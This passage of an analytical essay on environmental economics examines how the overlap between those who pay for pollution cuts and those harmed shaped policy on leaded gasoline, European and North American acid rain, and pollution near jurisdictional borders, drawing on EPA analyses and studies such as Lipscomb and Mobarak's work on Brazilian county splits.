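| Refining cost | 608 |

The agency based its figure for children on the 172,000 whose blood lead would stay below 25 micrograms per deciliter, the level at which doctors were supposed to intervene. It counted $900 per child for medical care and an average of $2,600 for extra teaching. It left out any lasting damage that treatment and teaching could not repair, and any benefit to children who were below 25 anyway. Counted this narrowly, the benefit to children's health was slightly less than the refining cost.

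EPA based its much larger estimate of the benefit for adults on two new studies that used the national survey to link blood lead to blood pressure in men. For 1986, it projected 1.8 million fewer cases of high blood pressure, 5,323 fewer heart attacks and 5,134 fewer deaths. The avoided deaths make up 87% of the blood pressure benefit, even though EPA valued each at only $1 million, near the low end of its range. Three years later, it used $3 million in the ozone analysis.

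This estimate was much less certain than the others. Goldstein called the causal link unproven. He pointed out that studies of thousands of lead workers, many with far more lead in their blood, had not generally found more heart attacks and strokes. EPA published the figures but did not rely on them for the 1985 limit. Even without them, the benefits were about three times the cost.

EPA counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths only among white men aged 40 to 59, because it had the best data for them. This group also held most of the senior posts in government and industry. But EPA was not yet ready to use the blood pressure studies when it chose the strictest limit it had considered, and it gave children's health as a main reason. If officials had acted mainly to protect themselves, those studies should have been decisive.

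The analysis seems to have affected the decision. Albert Nichols, who co-wrote it, said in EPA Journal that the large health gains helped speed up the rule and contributed to its tight schedule. When EPA later reviewed 15 of its cost-benefit analyses, it found that the lead analysis had produced the largest increase in net benefits, $6.7 billion, by recommending much stricter standards.

### Who paid and who was harmed

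EPA expected refiners to pass their costs on to drivers. If refiners passed on everything, drivers would pay $608 million in 1986 and save $1,101 million through cheaper maintenance and better fuel economy. Drivers as a group would therefore gain $493 million, even without counting health benefits. Lead corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs, so part of the damage fell on the cars of the drivers who would pay for the regulation.

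EPA didn't calculate the payers' share of the benefit, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Savings on cars alone make up 57% of the total benefit if the benefits of lower blood pressure are excluded, and 14% if they are included. The 14% figure is too low, because many of the men whose deaths the limit would prevent were also drivers. If all of them were, the payers' share would be about 80%.

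Price discouraged drivers from buying unleaded gasoline. It cost refiners less than two cents a gallon more to make, but drivers paid about seven cents more for it. EPA suspected that filling stations kept leaded fuel cheap to attract customers. The agency estimated that low-lead fuel would save $17 a year in maintenance on a car driven 10,000 miles. At 15 miles to the gallon, a seven-cent difference comes to about $47 a year, so a driver who switched alone would lose money. If stations had charged only two cents more, the fuel would have cost that driver about $13 extra a year, less than the maintenance savings.

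Health gave individual drivers even less reason to switch. Schwartz and colleagues note that each driver bore only "an infinitesimal fraction" of the damage from their own exhaust. If a parent bought unleaded fuel, their child would still breathe everyone else's fumes. Because of this free riding within one country, the use of lead would not have ended without a rule, even if the victims and the people paying for the change had been exactly the same.

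Some drivers also misjudged the harm to themselves. About 16% of those whose cars required unleaded gasoline used leaded anyway, usually to save money. EPA Journal reported that this cost them about 19 cents a gallon in poorer performance and extra repairs.

The children harmed most were the least likely to live in households that would pay for taking lead out of gasoline. Among preschool children in the national survey, 13.5% of Black children had blood lead of at least 30 micrograms per deciliter, compared with 2% of white children. Paint and other sources contributed to this gap, but so did traffic, which was densest in city centers. Argonne National Laboratory's *Effects on minority and low-income households of the EPA proposal* projected that poor and minority families with small children would gain more than the average household from less lead in gasoline. Many of these families owned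 no car, so they would pay nothing.

Before the limit, these families had breathed the exhaust without getting the cheap fuel. They had little power to change this, and better-off drivers could think of lead poisoning as a problem of old paint in poor neighborhoods. But the payers and victims overlapped. Argonne found that low-income and Hispanic households with cars were more likely than average to need leaded fuel, so the limit would cost them comparatively more. More than 85% of white preschool children also had at least 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, so most payers with young children were harming them, usually without knowing it.

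### The slow end abroad

Poorer countries kept lead in gasoline much longer, although there too the harm fell on people who lived beside the traffic. Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used leaded gasoline less than twenty years earlier. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) announced the worldwide end of its use in vehicles in August 2021, after Algeria used up its last stocks in July.

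The BBC attributes the delay to cost, since leaded fuel was cheaper to produce. The extra cost of unleaded fuel is a heavier burden in a poor country, where people can also pay less to lower their risk of death. A government there could therefore find the switch too expensive even if its own citizens received the whole benefit. But low income did not make a ban impossible. India had already stopped using leaded fuel when UNEP began its campaign in 2002, according to East Coast Radio's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*.

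Poor information also seems to have mattered. An EPA guide for other countries lists policy makers' uncertainty about alternatives, costs and benefits among the most important obstacles to a phase-out. American research had reduced that uncertainty in the United States, but officials elsewhere still had to learn of the research and work out what it meant for their own refineries. Rob de Jong of UNEP told the BBC that the campaign invested heavily in public awareness and in showing what lead did to children.

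The last countries to stop using leaded gasoline included North Korea, Myanmar, Afghanistan, Iraq and Yemen. Most had been through war or had authoritarian governments, so the people who breathed the exhaust had little chance to vote out the officials who allowed it. If politicians protect the people who elect them, as Knittel argues, we would expect delay in such places even though the harm was entirely local.

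UNEP estimates that ending leaded gasoline prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year and saves the world economy $2.44 trillion. Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* traces the dollar figure to a 2010 study led by scientists at California State University, Northridge. That figure includes the benefits of lower crime as well as better health, so it depends partly on a link between lead and crime that is harder to establish than lead's effect on children's test scores.

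Resources' *Measuring the Benefits of Reduced Exposure to Lead* cites an estimate that lower exposure to lead from all sources raised the lifetime earnings of each year's newborns in the United States by $110 billion to $320 billion. The article lowers this to between $70 billion and $150 billion because newer research finds a weaker link between cognitive ability and earnings. These estimates cover about two decades of cuts in lead from paint and other sources as well as gasoline, so they are not directly comparable with the $600 million that EPA counted for children's health in 1986. But even $70 billion is more than a hundred times EPA's figure, which included only the cost of treating and teaching the children and left out the earnings they would lose as adults.

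## Acid rain: states that received it and states that sent it

Lead from exhaust mostly harmed people near the traffic, but the sulfur in acid rain can fall several countries away, and some countries send out far more than they receive. This makes acid rain the best of the four cases for testing the overlap explanation. European governments in the 1980s faced the same pollutant and could buy the same equipment to remove it, but they stood to gain very different amounts from a joint cut in emissions.

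### Where the sulfur lands

Sulfur dioxide forms sulfuric acid in the atmosphere, and the acid falls with rain and snow or settles as dry particles. Sulfur can stay in the air from 15 minutes to a week, so it may land beside the power plant that emitted it or in another country.

The acid washes the calcium that trees need out of the soil and carries aluminum into lakes and rivers, where the metal poisons fish. According to Works in Progress' *The end of acid rain* (2023), soils and lakes can neutralize acid up to a limit. *Optimal Acid Rain Abatement Policy for Europe* (Halkos and Hutton, 1994) adds that the limit depends on the local ecology, so a ton of sulfur does more harm in some places than in others.

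Menz and Seip credit a researcher named Brøgger with showing in 1881 that pollution from Britain reached Norway. The subject got little attention until the late 1960s, when the Swedish scientist Svante Odén blamed foreign pollution for the acid in Swedish lakes. He had samples from 600 lakes and records of falling salmon catches.

European governments set up a shared network of monitoring stations to establish which countries' sulfur was landing where. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute uses the network's data to draw up deposition tables, with a column for each emitting country and a row for each receiving country. *A Tale of Two Collectives* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1994) reprints the table for 1985 and explains it using Belgium, which emitted 226,000 tons of sulfur that year. About 42,800 tons landed in Belgium itself, 24,700 in West Germany, 23,800 in France and 1,100 in Denmark. About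 a third fell outside the 26 countries in the table, much of it presumably at sea.

Belgium's self-deposition, the share of its pollution that landed on its own territory, was 19%. If Belgium had cut its emissions by 1,000 tons, about 189 fewer tons would have fallen on Belgium and five fewer on Denmark. These fractions hardly change from year to year.

The same data give the following picture for the countries that mattered most in the dispute. Amounts are in thousands of tons of sulfur.

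| 1985 | Norway | Sweden | West Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emitted | 50 | 146 | 1,198 | 1,862 |
| Landed at home | 11 | 43 | 360 | 476 |
| Landed in the other 25 countries | 8 | 34 | 439 | 367 |
| Received from the other 25 countries | 94 | 176 | 415 | 71 |
| Share of emissions that landed at home | 23% | 29% | 30% | 26% |
| Share of deposits that came from home | 11% | 20% | 46% | 87% |

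Britain sent its neighbors five times as much sulfur as it received from them, and Norway received twelve times as much as it sent. But the share of Britain's emissions that fell on Britain was not unusually small. If each ton did equal harm wherever it fell on land and no harm at sea, the payers' share of the benefit from a cut that Britain made alone would have been 56%, the same as Sweden's. The real British figure was probably lower, because sulfur easily damaged many Scandinavian lakes.

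The countries differed much more in what they could gain from a treaty than from acting alone. If all 26 had cut their emissions by the same percentage, Norway would have received 2.1 fewer tons for every ton it cut, compared with 0.23 if it had acted alone. The figures for Sweden are 1.5 and 0.29, for West Germany 0.65 and 0.30, and for Britain 0.29 and 0.26. A treaty would therefore have multiplied Norway's benefit per ton cut by about nine and hardly changed Britain's. Murdoch and Sandler do not make this calculation, but it follows from their table.

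The table leaves out sulfur deposits that nobody could trace. In October 1985 a British minister told Parliament that British sulfur made up 17.4% of Norway's deposits from known sources in 1980, but only 9.8% of all its deposits (Hansard, 1985). The origin of more than 40% of Norway's sulfur was therefore unknown, which gave a reluctant government some room to argue.

### Three governments and one treaty

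Norway and Sweden pushed hardest for international cuts in sulfur emissions. They cut their own emissions by 61% and 67% between 1980 and 1990, but domestic cuts alone could not save their lakes, because most of the sulfur came from abroad. In Norway, 89% of traced sulfur deposits came from outside the country.

In 1979 most European governments, the United States and Canada signed a convention on air pollution that crosses borders. It set no limits on emissions, but the parties to its Helsinki Protocol of July 1985 promised to cut sulfur emissions by at least 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta note in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994) that negotiators chose 30% for political reasons, without working out how much acid the lakes and forests could tolerate.

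Britain refused to sign. Its environment department was willing, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it. British officials objected to measuring cuts from 1980, because Britain could easily have met the target if cuts had been measured from the early 1970s. Its emissions had fallen by more than 20% since 1970, though Works in Progress attributes this mostly to a weak economy. The main British opponent of cuts was the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations and was the country's largest polluter. It denied that sulfur emissions were making lakes acidic and warned that cleaning up the emissions would be extremely expensive.

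The overlap explanation accounts for Britain's indifference to Norwegian lakes, but acid rain also did damage in Britain. More sulfur landed on Britain than on Norway and Sweden combined, and 87% of the sulfur whose source was traced came from Britain itself. Acid had badly affected at least 60 British lakes, beech forests were dying back, and old sculptures were wearing away. The government could have dealt with nearly all of this without help from abroad. It did not, which suggests that it thought the damage was slight or the cost was high.

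Both beliefs weakened during the 1980s as evidence of damage at home accumulated and the generating board lowered its estimate of the cost. Britain joined the next sulfur treaty, signed in Oslo in 1994. That year, new equipment worth £700 million began removing sulfur at Drax, a single British power station. As with CFCs, British policy changed although the country's physical exposure had not. We cannot tell from the record how much of the change was due to the evidence and how much to the lower cost estimate.

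West Germany is the best evidence for the overlap explanation. It opposed international cuts until 1982, when it changed sides after reports of extensive damage in its own forests. *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*, by Wetstone and Rosencranz, describes how this discovery and Scandinavia's acid lakes alarmed vulnerable countries. West Germany still sent out about as much sulfur as it received, but its citizens now believed that they were among the victims. By 1990 it had cut its emissions by 71%, compared with 23% in Britain.

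The Greens also entered West Germany's parliament in 1983, and companies that sold pollution-control equipment had an interest in strict rules. West German trees were not clearly in worse condition than British ones. In the figures that Murdoch and Sandler use, 14% of West Germany's conifers had lost more than a quarter of their needles, compared with 27% of Britain's. But forest covered 30% of West Germany and only 10% of Britain, so a West German voter was more likely to live near a damaged wood and to care about it. The figures do not show how much of the damage in either country came from acid rain.

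### Pushers, draggers and those in between

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's 1994 article generalizes such differences by sorting countries according to how vulnerable their environment is and how much emission cuts would cost them relative to the size of their economy.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost of cuts | Bystander | Pusher |
| High cost of cuts | Dragger | Intermediate |

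The scheme predicts that pushers will demand strict rules, because they have much to gain and little to pay, and that draggers will resist. Bystanders could cut emissions cheaply but have little reason to, and intermediates suffer from the pollution but would find the cuts expensive, so both should take positions in the middle.

The scheme resembles the rule that payers gain when sB > C, with vulnerability in place of sB. However, it treats each country as a single payer, and counts a country as vulnerable if it scores high compared with the others in the same negotiation. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta measured vulnerability to ozone loss partly by skin cancer rates. For acid rain, they used maps of how much acid each country's ecosystems could tolerate. The maps dated from 1991, six years after the Helsinki Protocol, and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta acknowledged that using them was second best.

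The predictions largely held for ozone but were much less accurate for acid rain. In their 2002 review, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that only the pushers behaved as expected. Draggers, bystanders and intermediates were all mostly passive about sulfur in the 1980s and early 1990s. Neither low costs nor a vulnerable environment was enough on its own to make a government active.

Even on ozone, the scheme misclassified two important countries. It classed West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, but both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations. Falling costs may explain this. Substitutes were on the way in the United States, and the West German government announced a complete phase-out after concluding that alternatives to most of the chemicals were nearly ready for sale.

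Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that new technology or new information about damage can move a country from one group to another. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because almost any behavior will fit if researchers can reclassify a country after it changes its policy. A stricter test would use a record of what each government believed about harm and cost before it took a position.

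Sprinz (1992) studied support for the European acid rain treaties in the dissertation *Why Countries Support International Environmental Agreements*, using pollution data, opinion surveys and interviews with experts. He found that both the pattern of pollution and domestic politics helped explain which governments supported the treaties. Domestic politics included a contest between the industries that polluted and the firms that sold the means to stop the pollution.

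### Why sulfur fell faster than nitrogen oxides

Murdoch and Sandler tested the effect of self-deposition directly, using emissions from 26 European countries. They expected a government to cut more if more of its own pollution landed at home. For the years after the Helsinki Protocol, they counted only cuts beyond the required 30%, treating those as voluntary. Their model also included national income, dependence on coal, political freedom and how much each country benefited from its neighbors' cuts.

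In the preferred model, a country with self-deposition ten percentage points higher cut emissions by about 89,000 tons more, but the result was only marginally significant. Without the Soviet Union and Turkey, the estimate ranged from 57,000 to 108,000 tons, depending on what else was in the model. Self-deposition was between 14% and 34% for nearly all the countries, a range so narrow that even a strong effect would be hard to detect.

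The evidence of free riding was much clearer. Countries made smaller voluntary cuts in sulfur emissions when other countries' cuts kept more sulfur off their territory. Richer countries and those with more political freedom cut more. The amount of forest a country had made no measurable difference. This is some evidence against any explanation based on the German case, although forest area is a crude measure of the damage a country expects.

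Many of the cuts came before the treaty. By 1985, ten of the 26 countries had reduced their sulfur emissions by more than 30% since 1980. France had cut its emissions by 56% while replacing coal and oil with nuclear power, which it would have done without acid rain. For these countries, the protocol may have done little more than record cuts they had already made. Murdoch and Sandler expected later treaties to follow the same pattern, with governments agreeing to a standard once most of them could meet it.

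Nitrogen oxides, which also form acid, are a useful comparison because the same governments dealt with both pollutants under the same convention. In Sofia in 1988, the governments agreed only to return emissions to their 1987 level by the end of 1994, and some countries struggled to do even that.

Nitrogen oxides stay in the air for at least two days and usually travel farther than sulfur. Britain received 26% of its own sulfur emissions but less than 3% of its own nitrogen oxides, and for West Germany the figures were 30% and 7%. The countries in the table therefore had less to gain at home from cutting nitrogen oxides than from cutting sulfur, and they cut nitrogen oxides less, as the overlap explanation predicts.

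The two pollutants also came from different sources. In 1980 power plants produced 47% of Europe's sulfur emissions and vehicles only 4%, but vehicles produced 54% of the nitrogen oxides. A government could order a few power stations, many of which it owned, to cut sulfur, but cutting nitrogen oxides meant changing millions of voters' cars. Scientists were also less certain about the harm from nitric acid.

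Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent's revised study (1997) covers 25 countries, and their model again worked well for sulfur and less well for nitrogen oxides. In the 1994 version, self-deposition had no significant effect on cuts in nitrogen oxides. The difference between the pollutants therefore fits the overlap explanation, but the number and kind of polluters could explain it just as well.

### A country that loses by cooperating

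Governments that behave this way fail to make some worthwhile cuts. In 1989 the economist Karl-Göran Mäler modeled the problem as a game between European countries. He found that Europe as a whole would gain from cooperating, but some countries would lose unless the others compensated them. The textbook chapter *Strategic Interactions and the Environment* illustrates how this can happen with an invented game between Britain and Sweden.

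In the game, Britain and Sweden each emit 500 units of sulfur dioxide if they ignore acid rain. Cutting *a* units costs a country 0.15*a*², in thousands of pounds, so each further unit costs more than the last. If the two countries still emit *E* units in total, acid rain does damage worth 0.02*E*² in Britain and 0.05*E*² in Sweden.

From these formulas, one more unit of cuts costs a country 0.3a. It saves Britain 0.04E and Sweden 0.1E. A government that thinks only of its own country keeps cutting until the cost of the next unit equals its own saving:

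Britain: 0.3a = 0.04E

Sweden: 0.3a = 0.1E

Britain therefore cuts 91 units and Sweden 227, which leaves 682. If they cooperate, each counts the damage in both countries, so the condition for both becomes 0.3a = 0.14E. Each then cuts 241 units, and 517 remain. The table shows each country's earnings from burning coal minus the damage it suffers, in millions of pounds.

| | Britain | Sweden | Together |
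|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 27.0 | 6.5 | 33.5 |
| They cooperate | 23.4 | 15.4 | 38.8 |

Cooperation makes the two countries 5.3 better off in total, but Britain loses 3.6. It has to cut emissions by another 150 units, while Sweden cuts only another 14. Of every pound of damage that the extra cuts prevent, 71 pence would have fallen on Sweden and 29 pence on Britain. Britain would agree if Sweden made it a side payment of more than 3.6, which Sweden could afford because it gains 8.9.

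Halkos and Hutton also single out Britain as a country that could lose from an efficient European agreement, because it might value the cleaner air at less than the cost of its cuts. They point out that a side payment need not be money. Governments also bargain over trade, fisheries and military spending, and one that loses on acid rain may accept the loss in exchange for a concession on another issue. If that is impossible, countries can settle for a weaker agreement under which nobody loses, but the total gain is then smaller.

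Such estimates for real countries are circular. Nobody had good figures for the damage from acid rain, so researchers inferred it from policy. They assumed that each government was already cutting emissions to the point where cutting another ton would cost as much as the national damage it prevented. A country whose government had done little therefore appears in the model to suffer little damage. If Britain held back because its generating board had misjudged the science, the model would still give it a low damage figure. These games show why a country might refuse to cooperate, but they are poor evidence that Britain refused for that reason.

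### The Midwest, the Northeast and Canada

In North America, sulfur from coal-burning power plants in Ohio, Indiana and nearby states drifted to New York's Adirondack lakes, New England and eastern Canada. Cutting these emissions would raise electricity bills in the Midwest and threaten the jobs of miners who dug high-sulfur coal, while most of the known damage was downwind. The Americans who were harmed shared a country with the people who would pay for the cuts, and the Canadians did not, but neither group could vote in the states the sulfur came from.

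The conflict kept Congress from acting for ten years. In 1980 Congress ordered a decade of research. Works in Progress describes this as well meant but says it created a "decade-long vacuum in political action". The Reagan administration argued that the media were exaggerating the damage and that a solution would cost too much. In 1983 a panel of experts appointed by the administration concluded that acid rain was a real problem and that the country should look for solutions, but no law followed.

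Canadian scientists attributed at least half of their country's acid rain to the United States. Canada signed the Helsinki Protocol, but the United States did not. At one point acid rain was the biggest issue between the two governments, and Canada's environment minister accused the Americans of dumping their garbage on their neighbors.

Brian Mulroney, the Canadian prime minister, instead cultivated Reagan's friendship, and in 1988 he told a joint session of Congress that acid rain had killed almost 15,000 Canadian lakes and damaged 150,000 more. He also stressed that pollution crossed the border in both directions, and that Canada was already making cuts that protected American lakes and forests. According to Works in Progress, this argument helped win over the United States, and Canada probably would not have had the same success without damage on the American side.

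The politics changed in 1989. George H. W. Bush, who had promised to be an environmental president, took office and proposed an acid rain law. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, stepped down as Senate majority leader, and George Mitchell of Maine, a state downwind of the power plants, replaced him. Congress passed the law in 1990 as part of broader amendments to the Clean Air Act.

The law aimed to cut annual sulfur dioxide emissions to about 10 million tons below their 1980 level. It gave power plants a limited number of allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. To comply, a plant could install pollution controls, switch to coal with less sulfur, or buy allowances from plants that had cut more than required. The limits applied to the largest polluters from 1995 and to most other power plants from 2000.

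This arrangement made the cuts cheaper and gave Congress a way to compensate the region that had most to lose. During the first phase, plants in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois received 200,000 extra allowances a year, which they could sell.

Within about two years, the Senate leadership, the presidency, relations between the two countries and the expected cost of the cuts had all changed. The location of the victims helps to explain why the law took ten years, and why Maine's senator was keener on it than West Virginia's. But it had not changed, so it cannot explain why the deadlock ended when it did. The research program reported in 1990 that many American lakes were acidic, but by then Congress was already working on the law.

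Between 1990 and 2019, American sulfur dioxide emissions fell by more than 90%.

### A benefit that few people had counted

The debate of the 1980s was mainly about lakes, fish and forests. In 2005 Lauraine Chestnut and David Mills estimated that in 2010 the acid rain program would bring benefits worth $122 billion a year at a cost of about $3 billion, in 2000 dollars. That cost was less than half of what analysts had predicted in 1990. Most of the estimated benefit was to human health, because sulfur dioxide turns into fine particles that can cause fatal heart and lung disease when people breathe them in.

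The two large American studies that linked fine particles to early death appeared in 1993 and 1995, after Congress had passed the law. Governments could not have acted on that evidence, although Works in Progress lists better health first among the national interests that set acid rain apart from climate change.

Health played some part in the debate, however. The federal government had limited sulfur dioxide since the early 1970s because high concentrations harm breathing. The 1990 amendments also covered urban smog and toxic chemicals, so many members of Congress probably voted for the whole package believing it would protect their constituents' health. But they had no reason to think that the acid rain provisions would save so many lives.

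Counting the health benefit also changes who appears to have gained. On Chestnut and Mills's figures, C/B is about 0.025, so a group that paid the entire national cost would still come out ahead if it received more than about 2.5% of the benefit. The fine particles reached New York and Ontario, but they also polluted the air in the Ohio Valley, where many of the power plants' own customers lived. If people in the Midwest received a tenth of the benefit, their share was worth $12 billion a year, four times the program's national cost.

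Midwestern politicians had spent a decade resisting a law that would save the lives of many of their own voters. They thought they were defending the region's interests, because they saw the damage as far away in the Adirondacks and their own region would have to pay to prevent it. If the particle studies had come out in 1980, a law might have passed much sooner, even if nothing else had been different.

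## Pollution near borders: what regulators do when the victims live elsewhere

Europe's sulfur data were a weak test of whether governments neglect foreign victims, because countries differed little in the share of their sulfur that fell on their own land, but differed in wealth, politics and sources of energy. Pollution near borders allows a cleaner comparison. On both sides of a county line, people put the same kind of waste into the same river, the same equipment can treat it, and often the same state agency sets the minimum standards. The main difference is which county's voters live downstream. If local officials cared equally about everyone, they would have no reason to tolerate more pollution just above the line than farther upriver.

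### Rivers that cross national borders

In *International Spillovers And Water Quality In Rivers*, Sigman (2001) used United Nations monitoring records to compare international rivers with rivers that stay inside one country. Stations just upstream of a national border recorded higher biochemical oxygen demand than similar stations elsewhere. Biochemical oxygen demand is the amount of oxygen microbes use to break down the organic matter in a liter of water, and sewage raises it. Sigman concluded that free riding may increase pollution substantially.

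But the result did not hold up once she allowed each country its own baseline. A country with many stations near its borders may have dirty rivers everywhere, for reasons unrelated to its neighbors.

The records have other weaknesses. Only 96 of the 291 stations that reported this pollutant were on a river that crossed or formed a national border, many of those in Europe (Sigman 2002, *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources*). Upstream governments also have a motive to report their cleaner readings selectively, which would hide part of the effect. Sigman also found slightly less pollution in rivers shared by countries that trade a lot with each other, at least outside the European Union, possibly because a trading partner can disguise a side payment as a trade concession or a government contract.

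Dams are harder to misreport than water pollution. *Damming the Commons* (Olmstead and Sigman, 2015) mapped major dams around the world and found more of them on stretches of river some distance upstream of a foreign country. It also found some evidence that water treaties and multinational funding reduce this tendency.

### Brazil's moving county lines

Sigman could not compare the same stretch of river before and after a border appeared, because national borders rarely move, but in Brazil, county borders changed often. *Is there an economic payoff from creating new local governments?* (2026) reports that the number of municipalities, or counties, rose 34%, from 4,124 in 1988 to 5,507 in 1996. Generous federal subsidies and lenient rules encouraged districts to break away, until a constitutional amendment in 1996 effectively stopped new splits.

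Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, used these changes to study river pollution. Suppose a monitoring station stands 6 km upstream of the point where the river leaves the county. If the district downstream then breaks away, the border is only 3 km from the station along the river. The station and the houses around it have not moved, but some of the people downstream who drink the water or bathe in it now vote for a different mayor.

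Their model describes an official who decides how much pollution to allow at each point *x* on a river that leaves the county at *b*. The official weighs what people at *x* gain from polluting against the harm to residents between *x* and *b*, and ignores everybody beyond *b*. If people live evenly along the river and pollution fades exponentially as it flows, the harm that the official counts from one more unit of pollution is

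1 − e^−(*b* − *x*).

When a river of length 1 runs through a single county, *b* = 1 and the official at *x* = 0.4 counts a harm of 0.45 per unit. If the county splits in the middle, *b* becomes 0.5 and the official at the same spot counts only 0.10. The harm to people along the river is still 0.45, so the county's share of the benefit from cutting pollution there drops from 100% to 21%. At *x* = 0.6, just below the new border, the new county's official counts 0.33, the same as before the split.

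The model therefore predicts that pollution will rise faster and faster as a river approaches the border where it leaves a county. The rise should slow or reverse just past the border, because the next county protects its own people downstream. Pollution should also increase more along stretches of river that cross more borders.

Lipscomb and Mobarak had quarterly readings from 1990 to 2007 for 372 pairs of neighboring stations, and border changes affected 191 of the pairs. They compared each station with itself over time. Comparing different places could mislead, because authorities often put stations where pollution already worries them. They also allowed for the seasons, yearly changes in each river basin, and the counties' population, area and economic output.

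Oxygen demand rose by about 2.1% for every kilometer closer a station was to the exit border. The rise was 1.4% per kilometer at 10 km from the border and 2.0% at 1 km. Each extra border between two stations added 3% to 4%. A typical split adds one border and brings the exit point from 6 km to 3 km away, which raises pollution by about 9%. That would raise oxygen demand at an average station from 3.5 milligrams per liter to nearly 4, the level above which the United States considers water unfit for recreation.

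The evidence for what happens just downstream of the border is weaker. Pollution seemed to stop rising or to fall there, but the difference between the two sides was clearly significant in only some of Lipscomb and Mobarak's tests. In others it was marginally significant or not significant. When they looked separately at stations very close to a border, they had too few readings to tell whether pollution rose faster there.

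In the Brazilian study's simulations, if an upstream county gives people downstream half the weight of its own residents, the acceleration in pollution and the sudden change at the border are hard to see. We therefore can't tell from the data whether Brazilian officials ignored their neighbors completely or only gave them less weight.

### Were the borders the cause?

Counties that split were less rural and had more electricity and piped water than those that did not, so the splits were not random. If districts break away when they are growing, sewage would increase near the new borders even if every mayor took full account of the harm to neighboring counties.

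Lipscomb and Mobarak checked this in two main ways. First, they pretended that each split had happened earlier than it did and looked only at readings from before the real split. If growth explained the pattern, those readings should already have shown it. Second, they controlled for the split itself and used differences in how far the splits moved the nearest border. The table gives the results for pairs of stations.

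| Increase in pollution | Main estimate | Pretended earlier split | Controlling for the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per km closer to the exit border | 1.5% to 1.8% | −5.2%, not significant | 1.0% to 1.4%, not significant |
| Per extra border | 3.2% to 3.9% | 2.1% to 2.3%, not significant | 4.8% to 5.5% |

In the first check, the estimated effect of the false borders was more than half that of the real ones, and the margin of error was too wide to rule out some earlier growth. The second check supports the effect of extra borders but leaves the effect of distance uncertain.

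A third check looked at measures of water quality associated with soil erosion. A mayor can decide where people may build houses without sewers, but has little control over where soil washes off farmland. The erosion measures showed no consistent pattern near borders, as one would expect if local decisions about settlement were responsible.

Satellite images gave this mechanism some support. After a split, night lights brightened slightly more in riverside areas that had become the last tenth of the river's course through a county. The difference was only about 0.04% of average brightness, so it is hard to say how much of the pollution new settlements could explain. But in a 2002 survey, 1,595 of the 2,121 counties that reported water pollution named sewage from homes as a cause, more than named any other.

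The net effect of splitting counties on water quality is less certain than the final article suggests. In an earlier draft, *Decentralization and Water Quality*, Lipscomb and Mobarak (2007) also found that pollution rose toward exit borders, but that splitting a county had essentially no net effect on water quality. New counties received extra money from higher levels of government, and sanitation spending per person about doubled, which seemed to offset the damage. The 2017 article uses different controls and finds a net deterioration despite the extra money. The rise in pollution toward exit borders, which both versions report, is the result that bears on how officials treat outsiders.

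The size of the effect also depends on how much freedom officials have to set standards. Brazilian counties can make standards stricter than the federal and state minimums but cannot weaken them. A government that could weaken them might neglect its neighbors more.

### Downwind in the United States

American states can also let air pollution fall on their neighbors, because they run many environmental programs themselves and wind carries pollution across their borders. Helland and Whitford (2003), in *Pollution Incidence and Political Jurisdiction*, examined the toxic releases of American industrial facilities from 1987 to 1996. Facilities in counties that bordered another state released about 18% more into the air and 10% more into water than facilities elsewhere. Helland and Whitford argue that this happens because regulators want political support, which people in the next state cannot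 give them.

They compare different places, so they face the objection that Lipscomb and Mobarak tried to avoid. Border counties might have cheaper land, or fewer residents to complain. Many state borders also follow large rivers, which attract factories that need water or barges. Any of these could bring heavy industry to a border even if nobody wanted to send pollution across it.

Wind direction makes it possible to separate these explanations. If companies only want cheap land near a state line, it shouldn't matter whether the wind blows toward the line or away from it. *Gone with the Wind* (Monogan, Konisky and Woods, 2017) compares the locations of major air polluters across the continental United States with those of large producers of hazardous waste, using wind readings from 299 weather stations. The hazardous waste producers serve as a control group because they also need land, workers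 and roads, but gain much less from being upwind of another state.

The air polluters were significantly more likely than the control group to be near a downwind border. Monogan and colleagues found an even stronger tendency among facilities with highly toxic emissions. Cheap land doesn't easily explain this, unless land is cheaper on the downwind side and only air polluters take advantage of it.

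Companies may be as responsible for this pattern as regulators. The pattern was weaker in states with strong environmental programs and stronger in those that used financial incentives to attract heavy industry, which suggests that state policy matters. But it was also stronger in states with many environmental organizations, where companies may have been trying to avoid protests. If so, people near the plant still got more protection than people across the border, but because they could object rather than because an official had weighed one group against the other.

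A newer study, *Downwind and Out* (Morehouse and Rubin 2026), reaches a similar result for power plants by comparing their locations with county and state borders and prevailing winds. Coal plants were disproportionately in places where their smoke would miss the rest of their home county or state. Natural gas plants, which pollute less, did not follow this pattern. Both kinds of plant need land and power lines, so the difference suggests that smoke affected where coal plants were built. Coal plants also have needs that gas plants don't, such as large deliveries of fuel, but these wouldn't obviously favor sites near a downwind border.

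An earlier version of *Downwind and Out* estimated that 50% to 75% of the coal plants' emissions leave the state within 12 hours. Some counties that violate federal air standards receive substantial amounts of sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from coal plants in counties that meet those standards. The law then penalizes the county with the dirty air, although that county has no power over the plants.

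Smaller jurisdictions have the same problem. Hatfield and Kosec, in *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers*, found that American metropolitan areas with more local governments have dirtier air, including more of the toxic pollutants most closely associated with cancer. Areas with many governments might differ from those with few in other ways, so they relied on differences in the number of governments caused by natural topography. They estimate that the extra pollution lowers house prices by at least 3%.

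Sigman later studied what happened when American states took over enforcement of the Clean Water Act from the federal government. As Lipscomb and Mobarak report, she found that water quality downstream of these states was about 4% worse, at a cost of $17 million a year. This study is closer to the Brazilian one than to her work on international rivers, because she could follow the same stations before and after the states took over. The victims were fellow Americans, so living in the same country did not fully protect them once a state was in charge.

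### Making officials answer for the border

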